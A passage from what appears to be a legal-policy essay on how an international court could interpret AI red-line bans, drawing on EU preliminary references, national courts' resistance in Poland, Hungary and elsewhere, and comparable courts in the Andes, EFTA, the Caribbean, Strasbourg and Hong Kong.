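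The Danish judges rejected the Court of Justice's answer because they found that nothing their parliament had agreed to allowed them to follow it. They did not claim that the court had reasoned badly. Each country that joined an AI treaty would need to pass a law telling its judges to follow the central court's answers, and a vague law could cause the same problem years later.

### Poland's refusal outlives a government

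Poland's Constitutional Tribunal refused to accept the Court of Justice's rulings on judicial appointments, at the prime minister's request. The Court of Justice had ruled in two references, one decided the day before the Tribunal's judgment, that Polish courts could examine whether other judges had been properly appointed. *Assessment of the conformity to the Polish Constitution of selected provisions* (2021), the Tribunal's judgment K 3/21 of 7 October, held with two of twelve judges dissenting that the EU Treaty conflicted with the Polish constitution insofar as it gave courts that power or let them bypass the constitution.

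The Commission sued Poland, and the Court of Justice upheld its whole case on 18 December 2025 (C-448/23). According to the Court's *Rule of law* (2025), Poland had breached the primacy and uniform application of EU law, among other principles. National courts may not decide where the EU's powers end. They may raise doubts, even about one of the Court's own interpretations, only through a reference. The Court also held that Poland's Constitutional Tribunal was not an independent and impartial court, because of serious irregularities in the appointment of three of its judges and its president.

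Poland's Constitutional Tribunal replied that the EU court had no power to assess it, according to Brussels Signal's *EU's top court rules that Polish constitutional court is illegitimate* (2025). Notes from Poland's *Polish constitutional tribunal violated European law, rules EU court* (2025) reports that a former prime minister called the judgment a "usurpation" of power. Hungarian minister János Bóka accused the EU court of a "constitutional coup", according to The Budapest Times.

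By then Poland had a government that agreed with the Court of Justice, but it could not easily comply. Thomas Wahl (2026), in *ECJ Reprimands Polish Constitutional Court and Denies its Independence*, notes that the president can veto judicial reforms and that Poland could still face a fine. The government ignores the Tribunal, whose chief justice has counted more than 70 judgments that the government has not carried out. In May 2026 the Tribunal in turn rejected an order from the European Court of Human Rights to admit four judges elected by parliament, according to Notes from Poland's *Polish constitutional court endorses president's right not to swear in new judges* (2026).

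The German dispute was easier to end because the judges had identified something missing that the European Central Bank could supply. No document could satisfy the Polish Tribunal, because it denied that the Court of Justice had authority to decide the matter.

### Quieter resistance in Hungary and elsewhere

A state can also stop the question from reaching Luxembourg. In 2019 a Budapest judge who was trying a Swedish man asked the Court of Justice about the quality of court interpreting and the independence of Hungarian judges. Hungary's chief prosecutor challenged the reference, and the Supreme Court, the Kúria, declared it unlawful because it found the questions irrelevant to the case. The judge also faced disciplinary proceedings for a time.

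The Court of Justice ruled on 23 November 2021 (C-564/19) that a supreme court may not declare a reference unlawful on such grounds. The judge had to disregard the Kúria's decision, and Euronews (2021) quotes the Court's finding that EU law also forbids disciplinary proceedings against judges for making a reference. This protects judges' right to refer questions, but a judge who has seen a colleague face such proceedings may still decide not to refer one.

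Interference can be much harder to prove. Matevžič (2026), in *Bukla (C-26/25)*, describes an immigration case in which a Hungarian judge referred a question about secret evidence. The immigration office withdrew the disputed decision, so the judge had to withdraw the question. The office later issued a similar decision, and a different judge handled the case.

Domestic precedent may also keep Hungarian courts from applying the answer directly. Verfassungsblog's *To Uniformity and Beyond* (2025) explains that a chamber of the Kúria may not depart from the Kúria's published precedents without permission from a panel of 42 senior judges, even when a ruling from the EU Court of Justice requires it. Lower courts may depart from an ordinary precedent if they give reasons, but the losing party can then complain to the same panel. The article argues that this conflicts with *Simmenthal*, because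 judges should be able to apply an answer without first seeking approval from another domestic body.

The *Bukla* case shows how the filter can change an answer. A foreign footballer had lived in Hungary since 2005 and had two Hungarian children. The authorities refused him a settlement permit because a security agency considered him a threat, for reasons neither he nor the immigration office was allowed to see. In April 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that people in his position must learn at least the essence of the grounds against them. The Kúria's panel summarised this ruling correctly, according to Matevžič, but then introduced a different system, in which a public prosecutor reads the secret file and gives the judge an opinion, while the person concerned still learns nothing.

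Hungary had meanwhile ordered the footballer to leave and banned him for ten years. The court in Szeged made a second reference about him, and on 16 July 2026 the Court of Justice confirmed its first answer, holding that a prosecutor's involvement was not enough.

Judges in other countries have also avoided applying the Court of Justice's answers without openly rejecting them. In the *Lin* dispute, Romania's High Court twice told other courts in 2024 to apply a reading of national law that the Court of Justice has since called manifestly incompatible with its first ruling. Portuguese courts dismissed the Air Atlantis employees' claim for damages despite the Court of Justice's 2015 ruling in their favour, partly because that ruling cited case law that came after the Portuguese Supreme Court's 2009 decision against them.

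This kind of resistance is a greater risk for AI bans than open defiance. A supreme court could repeat the central court's definition of "autonomous replication" word for word, then add that an operator's general budget always counts as approval for each copy. Somebody would have to read the national judgments to notice, so a treaty should require courts to send their final decisions to the central court and publish them.

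Governments sometimes refuse openly too, but an election can change that. In a case the Commission brought, the Court of Justice ruled in April 2026 against a Hungarian law that the government presented as child protection. XpatLoop's *Outgoing Orbán Refuses to Comply with CJEU Ruling on Child Protection Act* (2026) quotes the departing prime minister's concerns about sovereignty and constitutional identity. Euronews' *Hungary moves to amend controversial child protection law after EU court ruling* (2026) reports that Hungary was moving to amend the law by September.

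### American courts and the court in The Hague

Outside the EU, judges have no principle of primacy to rely on. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties forbids a state to use its own law as an excuse for breaking a treaty. But that obligation falls on the state as a whole, and each country's constitution determines how its judges must treat it. Two cases about foreigners arrested in the United States show how much a state's treaty obligations can differ from what its courts will enforce.

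Under a 1963 convention, police must tell arrested foreigners that they may contact their consulate. American police often forgot, and many defendants learned of the right only after their trial, when state rules no longer allowed them to raise the violation. Mexico sued, and in 2004 the International Court of Justice held that the United States had violated the rights of 51 Mexicans and that American courts had to review their convictions and sentences despite those rules.

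*Sanchez-Llamas v. Oregon* (2006) involved two other foreigners, so the judgment about the 51 Mexicans did not cover them directly. The US Supreme Court read the convention differently from the international court. It held that the international court's reading deserved "respectful consideration" but did not bind American judges, because the US Constitution gives federal courts the task of deciding what a treaty means as federal law. The justices added that, under the international court's own Statute, its judgments bind only the parties to a case, and only for that case.

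Texas had sentenced José Medellín, one of the 51, to death for murder. President George W. Bush had instructed state courts to carry out the international judgment. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court accepted that the judgment bound the United States internationally, but ruled that it was not automatically law in American courts. The majority read UN members' undertaking to comply with such judgments as a promise of future action by their governments. Congress had not turned that promise into law, and the president could not do so alone. Texas executed Medellín that August, although the international court had ordered the United States to prevent it.

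An AI treaty could avoid part of this problem. The *Medellín* majority did not rule out treaties that give international judgments direct force in domestic law, and noted that Congress had passed a law to enforce awards in investment disputes. The treaty would need to state that national courts must follow the central court's answers, and Congress would need to enact that requirement. A judge who asks the central court a question would also be in a different position from one who receives a ruling that another government obtained.

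Two obstacles would remain in American law. First, some lawyers would argue that Congress cannot require federal judges to accept a foreign court's reading of federal law, and the reasoning in *Sanchez-Llamas* would support them. Second, a later statute overrides an earlier treaty. If the central court ruled a popular American product illegal, Congress could make it legal again domestically with an ordinary vote, though the United States would then be breaking the treaty.

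Officials sometimes follow a judgment even when they have no legal duty to do so. In 2004 the governor of Oklahoma spared another of the 51 Mexicans from execution and cited the international judgment among his reasons.

### China and outside interpreters

China does not accept the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, and it often opts out of treaty clauses that would send disputes there. In 2013 the Philippines started an arbitration against China over the South China Sea. China refused to take part, arguing that the dispute was really about sovereignty and sea boundaries, which it had excluded from arbitration. The arbitrators decided they could hear most of the claims, and in July 2016 they ruled largely for the Philippines. China declared the award null and void.

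China's record on trade is different. When it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, it accepted compulsory rulings on what its trade obligations mean. After it lost a case about its limits on rare earth exports, it abolished the export quotas and duties in 2015. When the Appellate Body stopped working, China joined the EU and others in a substitute appeal system. It has not rejected the system, though critics complain that it sometimes obeys the letter of a ruling and restores the policy by other means.

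China also promotes methods that leave the outcome to governments. In May 2025, China and more than thirty other countries signed a convention in Hong Kong creating an international mediation organisation, which can help states reach a settlement but cannot impose one.

American practice is similar. In 1985 the United States withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction, after the court agreed to hear Nicaragua's complaint about American support for armed rebels. In 2005, a year after losing the case about the 51 Mexicans, it left the agreement that had allowed Mexico to sue. Both powers have accepted outside rulings about tariffs and quotas, but both have rejected a court's authority in cases about the use of force, territory or criminal punishment. Both would probably see a ban on deceptive chatbots as more like a trade rule, but not a ban on autonomous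 replication.

### Systems that governments keep for themselves

The AI Act excludes military, defence and national security systems, whether a ministry or a private company runs them. The EU Treaty also leaves national security to each member state. If an army used an emotion-recognition program only to assess its own soldiers, nobody could ask the Court of Justice whether the Act's ban covered it.

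The exclusion covers only systems used exclusively for those purposes. A company that sold the same program to the army and to call centres would have to obey the ban for the call centres. The Court of Justice has also refused to let governments escape EU law merely by invoking national security. In October 2020, in *La Quadrature du Net*, it held that EU privacy law applied when France made telephone companies store everyone's connection data, even though France did so partly to protect national security.

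The French government responded by asking its highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, to declare that the Court of Justice had exceeded its powers. In April 2021 the French judges declined, but said they would not apply EU law in a way that left constitutional goals such as national security without effective protection. They then found that the terrorist threat justified most of the storage, as long as the government reviewed the threat regularly, so France kept most of its system without openly refusing the ruling.

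Campaigners' proposed red lines include bans on AI control of nuclear weapons and on weapons that choose human targets by themselves. A military exclusion like the AI Act's would remove both from the treaty altogether. Autonomous replication would be only partly covered, because an agent that is illegal on a company's servers could fall outside the treaty on a navy's.

### The objection from sovereignty

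Governments that reject an outside interpreter usually argue that they agreed to a text, not to foreign judges' later interpretations of it. Voters also cannot remove those judges, as they can a government that gives up too much. The objection is stronger for AI than for traded goods such as milk powder, because a ruling could decide which systems a country's laboratories may build while its rivals might be cheating.

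A state consents to the court when it joins the treaty and can leave if it regrets this, as Britain left the EU. But a treaty meant to prevent a catastrophe fails if the leading developer's home country leaves.

A better reply is that a government cannot claim the last word on a shared rule without other governments claiming it too. If Washington may decide what "replication" means for American laboratories, Beijing may do the same for Chinese ones, and the ban would then restrain each country only as far as that country chose. A government that fears its rival's AI programme more than it values freedom for its own should prefer a common interpreter, if it believes the rival will obey.

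Neither reply addresses the German judges' concern. They acknowledged that EU law would become less uniform if every country's courts could decide whether EU measures were valid. But they worried that if no national court could ever object, EU institutions could expand their own powers by interpretation, in effect amending the treaties without the states' consent. In the Polish case, the Court of Justice said that national judges should bring such doubts to it, but they would then be asking the Court to rule that it had itself gone too far.

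After the German judgment, the legal scholars Daniel Sarmiento and Joseph Weiler proposed that such disputes go to a mixed chamber of judges from the Court of Justice and national constitutional courts. The EU has not adopted the idea. It would suit an AI treaty well, because states could agree to it before the central court had any powers to defend. The chamber would consider only whether the central court had ruled on something outside the treaty, and could not replace a reading of "autonomous" merely because it disliked it.

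A treaty's drafters should expect some refusals in any case. Suppose the treaty has sixty parties, and each party's top court has a 2% chance of rejecting any given answer, independently of the others. The chance that at least one rejects it is about 70% (1 − 0.98^60 ≈ 0.70). These numbers are invented, but they suggest that perfect uniformity is an unrealistic goal for a large treaty. The effect of a refusal depends on where it happens, and may be small in a country with no AI developers or large data centres, at least until a developer moves there.

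### What concessions would cost

The drafters could make the court's jurisdiction optional, as the EU once did for preliminary references about cooperation on policing and criminal matters. From 1999, each member state could choose whether to let all its courts refer questions, only those of last instance, or none. By 2010, 19 of the 27 had opted in, while Britain, Ireland, Denmark and Poland were among those that had not. The system served as a transition until the ordinary rules fully replaced it in 2014.

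A world treaty has no comparable pressure to bring in the remaining states. Fewer than 80 of the UN's 193 members accept the International Court of Justice's general jurisdiction, and Britain is the only permanent member of the Security Council among them. If an AI treaty let states opt in, it should require long notice before they opt out, perhaps two years, and let the court finish pending cases. Otherwise a government could leave as soon as a question about its own developer reached the court.

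Security exceptions would probably bring in more of the states that matter, but they would also weaken the prohibitions more. World trade law lets a government take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests in certain situations, such as war. The United States argues that nobody can review such a decision. In 2019 a trade panel disagreed and held that it could check whether one of those situations existed. In 2022 other panels rejected the American security defence of tariffs on steel and aluminium, and the United States refused to accept the result. If each government could decide for itself when a security exception applied, it could exempt any laboratory with a defence contract.

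A narrower exception could let the court interpret a ban but not apply it to a secret programme. The EU's old rules on police cooperation similarly let the Court of Justice interpret the law but not review police operations. Under an AI treaty, the court could rule that starting another session of a model counts as replication, for navies as well as companies, without ruling on what one navy had done. Governments would know what they had promised, and inspectors or diplomats would have to deal with suspected breaches. But no court would establish that a military programme had broken the ban.

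For civilian systems with secret elements, *Bukla* offers a stricter model. The Court of Justice required that Hungarian judges be able to draw conclusions from the authorities' refusal to disclose their reasons, and to review the decision only on the grounds and evidence disclosed to them. It did not require that judges be able to declassify files. A treaty could likewise let a court count it against a developer or government if they withheld the records of what an agent did.

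Advisory answers would be easier for governments to accept than binding ones, and American judges might treat them much as they treat the interpretations of the International Court of Justice. Many courts would probably follow a well-reasoned opinion on the meaning of a technical word. But a national court is most likely to ignore such an opinion when a lot of money or military advantage depends on the result, which is also when a common meaning matters most.

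Under a duty to explain departures, a national court would have to send its objections back to the central court and wait for a reply before rejecting an answer. Lenaerts recommends this route and gives the *Taricco* cases as an example. In 2015 the Court of Justice told Italian judges to ignore certain time limits on prosecuting VAT fraud. Italy's Constitutional Court objected that this could breach the principle that the law must define crimes and penalties in advance, and it made a second reference. In December 2017 the Court of Justice accepted that Italian judges need not ignore the time limits if doing so would breach that principle. Unlike a refusal by the national court, a second reference also gives other governments a chance to comment.

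One disadvantage of the duty is that it suggests a court may depart from the answer once it has explained itself. Another is that it takes time, so for the few bans meant to prevent catastrophic harm, the first answer should apply until the court gives the second. The duty also would not stop a court like the Polish Tribunal, which explained its refusal in detail and denied that the EU court had any authority in the matter.

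Finally, governments could vote to overturn a ruling. Much depends on whether rulings take effect by default. Under the world trade rules before 1995, a ruling took effect only if every government agreed, so the losing country could block it. Since then, a panel's ruling has taken effect unless every government, including the winner, agrees to reject it, although a country can now stall a ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which no longer functions. An AI treaty could set a rule between these two. A ruling would apply immediately, but would lapse for the future if two-thirds of the parties voted against it within six months. With sixty parties, the losing country would need 39 others to vote with it.

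That gives an outvoted government an alternative to defiance. It also gives a rich government a reason to offer aid, chips or market access in return for votes, and judges who know that a vote is coming may soften a ruling so that governments don't reject it. The vote is probably still worth having. It should be combined with the duty to ask the court a second time, so that governments vote on an answer the court gave after considering the strongest objections.

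If a state still refused, the other parties could at least apply the ruling in their own territory. The developer of a banned chatbot could keep selling it at home but would lose its customers in 59 other countries, and most developers would rather change the product. The same pressure would not work on a government that ran a banned AI agent on its own servers and never intended to sell it.

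## Judging the model by similar procedures outside the EU

The EU's Court of Justice answers questions from countries that share a market, a budget and an elected parliament. The parties to a treaty on AI red lines would share none of these, so the EU may be a poor guide to how well their court would work. Governments have set up similar procedures in South America, the Caribbean, Hong Kong and parts of Europe outside the EU. The most used of these has received hundreds of questions in a year, while the least used has received one in almost three decades.

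A central court cannot make a rule uniform if nobody refers questions to it, so the number of questions is an obvious measure of success. That number can mislead if nearly all the questions come from one country or one type of dispute. How quickly the court answers and whether national authorities follow its answers also matter.

### The Andean Court and its trademarks

The Andean Court of Justice, in Quito, is a close copy of the EU's court. It interprets the law of the Andean Community, whose members are now Bolivia, Colombia, Ecuador and Peru. National courts of last instance must refer questions to it, and its answers bind them.

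The trade bloc itself has been a disappointment, which Helfer, Alter and Guerzovich, in *Islands of Effective International Adjudication* (2009), blame on political splits, economic shocks and weak national courts. They nevertheless found that its court had issued more than 1,400 rulings, making it the third most active international court. Over 90% of those rulings concerned intellectual property.

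For *Legal Integration in the Andes*, Alter and Helfer classified every preliminary ruling from 1984 to 2007 and did more than 40 interviews. In 1,285 cases, about 96% of the total, someone had challenged an agency's decision to grant or refuse a trademark, patent or similar right. For example, a dairy might want to register a yoghurt name that a rival thinks is too close to its own. The trademark office decides, the loser sues, and the last court to hear the case asks the tribunal in Quito how to compare two names.

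Helfer and Alter conclude in *The Andean Tribunal of Justice and Its Interlocutors* that specialised national agencies created the demand for the tribunal's rulings. They recount that governments rebuilt these agencies when reviving the bloc in the 1990s. A trademark office makes thousands of decisions a year, and many of the losing parties are companies with lawyers. The agencies also found the rulings useful because they needed consistent rules for future applications.

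*Islands of Effective International Adjudication*, a later book chapter with the same title as the article, describes how the court's rulings changed the agencies' decisions and procedures. The court's relationship with the agencies helped its judges oppose governments that the United States and drug companies were pressing to break Andean law. In 2001, for example, the court ruled against Peru for giving Pfizer a patent on a new use of the active ingredient in Viagra. But the court never had the same success in other areas of Andean law, where no comparable agencies produced a steady supply of disputes.

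The raw numbers also make the court look better than it is, because many of the requests must have repeated earlier ones. For decades, national courts of last instance had to refer a question even if the court had already answered it. On 13 March 2023 the court announced that they no longer had to (Tribunal de Justicia de la Comunidad Andina, 2023). One of the four rulings that made this change answered request number 391 of 2022. If the court numbers its requests in order, it received at least 391 that year, or 3.4 per million people in the four countries, compared with about 1.3 per million in the EU in 2025.

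All four of those requests dated from 2022, so each took less than fifteen months. *La implementación del acto aclarado en la Comunidad Andina* presents the four-step guide to the new rule that the court later adopted. The first two steps are to establish whether an Andean rule applies and whether the court has already explained it. At a workshop, teams practised by drafting decisions for real national files. An AI court should, from the beginning, excuse judges from referring questions it has already answered, as the EU does.

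### Advice for three small countries

Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein are in the EU's single market but not in the EU. Their courts can ask the EFTA Court, named after the European Free Trade Association, what the market's rules mean. They have no express duty to ask, and the answers are advisory opinions because the governments would not accept anything stronger (Verfassungsblog, 2019).

The EFTA Court (2025) counts 195 requests from 1994 to June 2025. Norway sent 93, Liechtenstein 51 and Iceland 46, and the other five came from Finland and Sweden, which joined the EU in 1995. Liechtenstein has about 40,000 inhabitants, roughly a tenth as many as Iceland, so population alone doesn't explain how many requests a country sends.

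The EFTA Court now receives 12 or 13 requests a year, according to *Advisory opinion cases at the EFTA Court* (Isaksen, 2026). That is about two per million people, a higher rate than the EU's, even though the EU makes some references compulsory. Liechtenstein accounts for much of the difference. *To refer or not to refer* (Fredriksen, 2024) counts 24 Norwegian requests from 2019 to 2023, or about 0.9 per million people a year.

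The court answers quickly. In 2025 it stopped preparing a report before each hearing, and its next ten opinions took about eight months on average, down from about eleven. The report had taken four to six weeks to draft and translate, so dropping it can explain at most half of the improvement. The court also saved time by holding no hearing in two of the ten cases.

Norwegian judges were slow to accept the procedure. Rett24's *The EEA law duty of loyalty or good faith* accuses the Supreme Court of a boycott, because it sent the EFTA Court no questions from 2002 to 2015 while deciding some 50 cases involving the shared rules. In 2013 the Supreme Court also declined to follow an EFTA Court opinion that a lower court had requested about shipyard workers' pay and expenses. It did not give the EFTA Court a chance to respond to the new arguments it found persuasive.

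Since then the two courts have handled their disagreements better. Fredriksen and Franklin (2024), in *The NAV Case in the EFTA Court and the Supreme Court*, describe two disputes in which Norway's Supreme Court doubted an earlier EFTA Court opinion and asked again. The EFTA Court changed its answer in *Fosen-Linjen*, about compensation for an unlawful award of a public contract, but not in *Campbell*, about a right of residence. In the ten years before Fredriksen and Franklin wrote, the Supreme Court had sent eleven cases to the EFTA Court, more than twice as many as Denmark's Supreme Court sent to the EU court.

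Norwegian courts had openly disagreed with an EFTA Court opinion only a few times, at least up to 2019. A harder test is now under way in Norway's Supreme Court. In February 2026 the EFTA Court advised it that the shared rules apply to the Norwegian continental shelf, where the country's oil and gas industry operates, although Norwegian governments had long argued the opposite (reported in Schjødt's *Saga Subsea*).

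### Questions nobody asked in Norway

For years, Norway's welfare agency, NAV, withheld sickness and similar benefits from people who spent time in another country of the European Economic Area without the agency's permission. Many of them were entitled to the money under EU rules that Norway had adopted in 2012. Pavone and Stiansen (2021), in *The Shadow Effect of Courts*, used government archives to reconstruct what happened. The agency decided at least 2,400 cases wrongly, courts convicted at least 78 people of fraud, and 48 went to prison. Fredriksen gives lower figures of more than 40 convictions and 36 prison sentences. One person who had lived in Norway since 1982 received a two-month sentence and a deportation notice after visiting a sick mother in Greece.

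Officials later blamed a collective misunderstanding, and the Norwegian translation of the rules had made one more likely. It defined a "stay" abroad with a word that means residence, so the agency concluded that short trips did not count. The Danish, French and German versions used words for a temporary stay.

From June 2017, the National Insurance Court, a tribunal that hears appeals against the agency, ruled at least nine times that the agency had neglected or broken the shared rules. The agency continued the practice anyway, so a bad translation cannot explain why it lasted so long. The agency did not appeal either, so few people outside the ministry knew about the dispute.

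On 19 November 2018 the tribunal wrote to the agency that it was considering referring a question to the EFTA Court. Within a month, the agency stopped processing complaints about travel. In January it asked the foreign ministry whether it could argue that the tribunal was not a real court and therefore had no right to refer questions. The ministry pointed out that the EFTA Court required little of a body for it to count as a court. The agency then recommended a change of practice, partly because this would make a referral less likely and leave Norwegian authorities more freedom to decide.

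The tribunal accepted the change and dropped its plan. But the agency had promised to change its treatment only of future cases involving short trips, and prosecutors kept bringing charges into the summer of 2019. The government did not publicly admit the mistake until October.

The possibility that a question would be referred achieved in weeks what years of internal warnings had not. It also let the government avoid a public ruling that would have helped the people it had already punished. Stiansen explains in the University of Oslo's *The shadow effect of courts* that such deals harm a court with few cases, because it needs important cases to build its authority.

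An AI regulator could easily behave the same way. If a judge considered asking the central court whether producing a warmth score counts as inferring emotions, the regulator could quietly drop that case and leave every similar order in place. A treaty could require regulators to publish any change in how they read a ban and a list of the earlier decisions it puts in doubt.

The scandal did lead Norwegian courts to refer more questions. The Supreme Court, which had upheld one of the convictions, sent the EFTA Court its first question in a criminal case in June 2020. The EFTA Court answered ten months later, and the Supreme Court followed the answer. The National Insurance Court also sent its first question in 2020, and three more by the end of 2023. Lund, one of its judges, found 197 cases involving the shared rules in 2023 alone in *EEA Law in the Norwegian National Insurance Court*. Most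 of them presumably raised nothing new, but two questions from 197 cases is still a small share.

### Twenty years of silence in the Caribbean

The treaty behind the Caribbean common market imposes the strictest duty to refer. Article 214 obliges every national court, even at first instance, to refer a question about the treaty to the Caribbean Court of Justice in Trinidad if the national court considers that it needs the answer to give judgment. The Caribbean court opened in 2005 and, according to its *CCJ Conducts CMC for First OJ Referral* (2026), received no references before 2026.

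SKNIS, the government information service of St Kitts and Nevis, lists possible reasons: few people knew about the procedure, governments had done little to publicise the rules, and claimants lacked money. According to an article in the St Vincent Times, national courts treated a narrow discretion as a wide one. The wording makes this easy, because the duty to refer applies only to a judge who has considered whether the treaty matters. The Caribbean judges reminded national courts of their obligation in 2012, but this had no visible effect for fourteen years.

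A shortage of disputes probably mattered at least as much as judges' reluctance to refer them. Companies and individuals can also apply to the Caribbean Court directly, with its permission, yet it had received fewer than 35 treaty cases of any kind when SKNIS counted them. The court published a manual and a video on references in 2022 and trained judges and lawyers with EU money.

The first reference came from Belize on 3 March 2026. A businessman and seven companies challenged a law that they said required companies with links to other Caribbean countries to file documents through a local agent. They relied on Article 177 of the treaty, which forbids certain anti-competitive conduct. The regulator they were suing asked the judge to refer the question but then told the Caribbean Court that the reference was premature.

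The Caribbean Court of Justice's *[2026] CCJ 3 (OJ) (RF)* (2026) rejected that objection. The judges relied heavily on EU case law and held that they would refuse a national court's question only in the most exceptional circumstances. They also advised national courts to refer when in doubt. On 3 July, four months after the question arrived, they answered that Article 177 governs how businesses behave and does not cover a state's regulations. Other articles might cover them, but the judge in Belize had not asked about those articles.

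The court replied in four months, which is very fast, but it had no other references to answer. Its reply ruled out one argument but did not settle whether the law was compatible with the rest of the treaty. The judges in Luxembourg sometimes widen a question to avoid such a result. A new court has more reason to do so, because those referring questions to it are inexperienced.

### Optional questions to Strasbourg

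The European Court of Human Rights mostly hears complaints from people who have already lost in national courts. Since August 2018, Protocol 16 to the European Convention on Human Rights has also let a state's highest courts ask it for advice while a case is pending. More than twenty of the Council of Europe's 46 members have ratified the protocol. Each chooses which of its courts may ask, and France named three and Georgia two, according to *Protocol No. 16 to the Convention for the Protection of Human Rights* in Verdragenbank, the Dutch treaty register.

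The European Court of Human Rights' *Advisory opinions* lists sixteen requests from courts in twelve countries as of late November 2026. The court had delivered ten opinions, refused four requests and discontinued one, and one from the Netherlands was pending. The subjects include surrogacy, hunting rights, a security guard with alleged links to Salafism, and a former nun who wanted to keep living in a convent. Two requests a year is not many, and the court delivered no opinions between December 2023 and March 2026.

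The procedure covers only questions of principle. This is partly why the court turned away requests from Estonia, Romania and Slovakia, where its existing case law already gave enough guidance. Rejecting such requests saves time for the Grand Chamber, the panel of 17 judges that writes the opinions, but it may discourage a national court that has already paused a case and drafted a question.

Ukraine's Supreme Court asked about the nun on 25 June 2025 and received the opinion on 5 March 2026, according to the Ukrainian Judiciary's *Protocol No. 16 to the Convention* (2026). That is a little over eight months, about as long as the EFTA Court takes on average to answer.

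The opinions do not bind anyone, but national judges have a good reason to follow them. The losing party can still complain to the Strasbourg court, which would probably take the same view in a binding judgment. In its first opinion, in 2019, the court allowed states to offer adoption instead of registering the intended mother of a child born to a surrogate abroad. France's Court of Cassation went further than the opinion required and let the registration stand, because it thought adoption would take too long in that family's case.

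An AI court that gave advice but could not hear a later complaint would lack this support. If governments will accept only advisory answers, the drafters should at least let the losing party in the national case complain to the court afterwards.

### Hong Kong's questions to Beijing

Hong Kong's constitution, the Basic Law, gives the Court of Final Appeal the last word on who wins a case, but gives the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, the last word on what the Basic Law means. Courts usually hold both powers. Mason, in *The Rule of Law in the Shadow of the Giant*, calls this separation a clear break with the common-law tradition, but does not think it necessarily erodes the values behind the rule of law. The Court of Final Appeal must ask the Standing Committee to interpret provisions on the central government's responsibilities, or on its relationship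 with Hong Kong, if their meaning affects a final judgment. Jiang and Villalta Puig, in *Article 158(3) of the Hong Kong Basic Law*, treat this reference procedure as a transplant from the EU's.

The court first made such a reference in 2011. An American investment fund, FG Hemisphere, held arbitration awards against the Democratic Republic of the Congo and tried to collect from money that a Chinese company owed Congo for mining rights. Congo claimed immunity. Hong Kong's courts had traditionally denied immunity in commercial disputes, whereas China gave foreign states complete immunity. On 8 June the court decided by three votes to two that Hong Kong had to follow China's policy, but it made the decision provisional and referred the underlying questions.

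The letter went through Hong Kong's justice secretary, who had intervened in the case to support immunity. The Hong Kong government's *SJ assists in transmission of letter on judicial reference* (2011) records that he forwarded it to an office of the central government on 5 July. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (2011) replied on 26 August, eleven weeks after the court's decision. As the law firm Mayer Brown (2011) had expected, the answer matched the court's provisional view, and the court applied it.

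The procedure worked quickly and nobody defied the answer. But the South China Morning Post's *Unpacking Hong Kong's laws 25 years after handover* counts five Standing Committee interpretations of the Basic Law in those 25 years, and only the one in the Congo case began with a court's request. In 1999, the Court of Final Appeal gave many children born on the mainland the right to live in Hong Kong. The local government asked Beijing for help, and within five months the Standing Committee narrowed the right to children who had a permanent resident parent when they were born. In 2016, it interpreted the rule on legislators' oaths while a Hong Kong judge was still considering whether two of them had lost their seats.

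Supporters of these interventions rely on the text of Article 158, which gives the Standing Committee the power to interpret the Basic Law without requiring a request, as Hong Kong's top court accepted in 1999. Critics reply that a government that loses in court can have the law reinterpreted. I-CONnect's *Two Kinds of Unconstitutional Constitutional Interpretations* discusses whether Hong Kong's judges could disregard an interpretation, though no judge has done so.

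Hong Kong's judges seem wary of inviting more interpretations from the Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress. In 2001 the Court of Final Appeal ruled that Chinese citizens born in the city have the right to live there, whatever their parents' status. It did not refer the question to the Committee, because it classified the provision as a local matter. That classification may have been correct, but one reference in 29 years does not suggest an easy relationship between the court and the Committee.

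A national judge who put a question to MIRI's proposed Executive Council would likewise be inviting the most powerful governments into the case.

### What the busy courts have in common

| Procedure | Must courts ask, and does the answer bind? | Questions | Origin | Time to answer | Do national authorities follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andean Court | Last-instance courts must; yes | At least 391 in 2022 | Four states, nearly all intellectual property | Under 15 months in four cases | Trademark and patent agencies mostly do |
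| EFTA Court | No; no | 12 or 13 a year | Three states, many fields | About 8 months | Usually, with a notable refusal in 2013 |
| Caribbean Court | All courts must; yes | 1 since 2005 | Belize, competition law | 4 months | Too early to tell |
| Protocol 16 | No; no | 16 since 2018 | Twelve states, many fields | About 8 months in one case | France did in 2019 |
| Hong Kong | Top court must on some subjects; yes | 1 since 1997 | State immunity | 11 weeks | Yes |

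A legal duty to refer questions seems to have little effect on whether courts refer them. The Caribbean duty is the broadest, yet it produced no references for two decades, while the EFTA Court regularly receives questions that no court is required to send. Whether the answers are binding does not explain the pattern either. This comparison covers only five very different places, so it can suggest causes but not prove them.

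Regular litigants seem more important. They bring similar disputes year after year, so their lawyers learn how the procedure works and judges get used to it. The Andean Court had trademark owners, and the EFTA Court gained a regular source of referrals once the National Insurance Court started to refer cases, but the Caribbean Court had neither.

A narrow technical field helps a court but isn't essential. The Andean Court's narrow field made its work manageable and kept it out of major political disputes, except for a few over medicines. The EFTA Court has done well with a wide range of questions, including some about sick pay and oil rigs.

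It is harder to judge how much the independence of national courts matters. Andean courts were often weak, yet they referred hundreds of questions because the law required it and trademark cases threatened nobody in government. Hong Kong's Court of Final Appeal had a strong reputation but made only one referral. Independence probably matters most when the answer could embarrass the government. The Norwegian tribunal could threaten its own ministry's agency with a referral only because the ministry had no power to stop it.

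Trust between the courts also helps, but it need not exist at the start. Norway's Supreme Court ignored the EFTA Court for more than a decade but later began sending it questions regularly. Fredriksen suggests several reasons for the change, including public criticism, lawyers' better knowledge of the shared rules, and the appointment of a former EFTA Court judge to the Supreme Court. The second questions in *Fosen-Linjen* and *Campbell* let the judges object without publicly breaking with the EFTA Court.

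### Would AI prohibitions meet these conditions?

A short list of banned AI practices is certainly a narrow field, but it is less settled than trademark law, where the method for comparing two product names hardly changes from one decade to the next. Judges would therefore have more reason to ask the same question again.

A plain prohibition would produce few regular litigants, since most developers will try to avoid breaching it. Requiring developers to apply for a licence before they release certain kinds of agent would produce far more disputes. If, to use invented figures, regulators across all the participating countries decided 2,000 applications a year and 2% of those decisions led to a question, the central court would receive 40 questions a year. Decisions by the Andean trademark offices led to disputes in much the same way.

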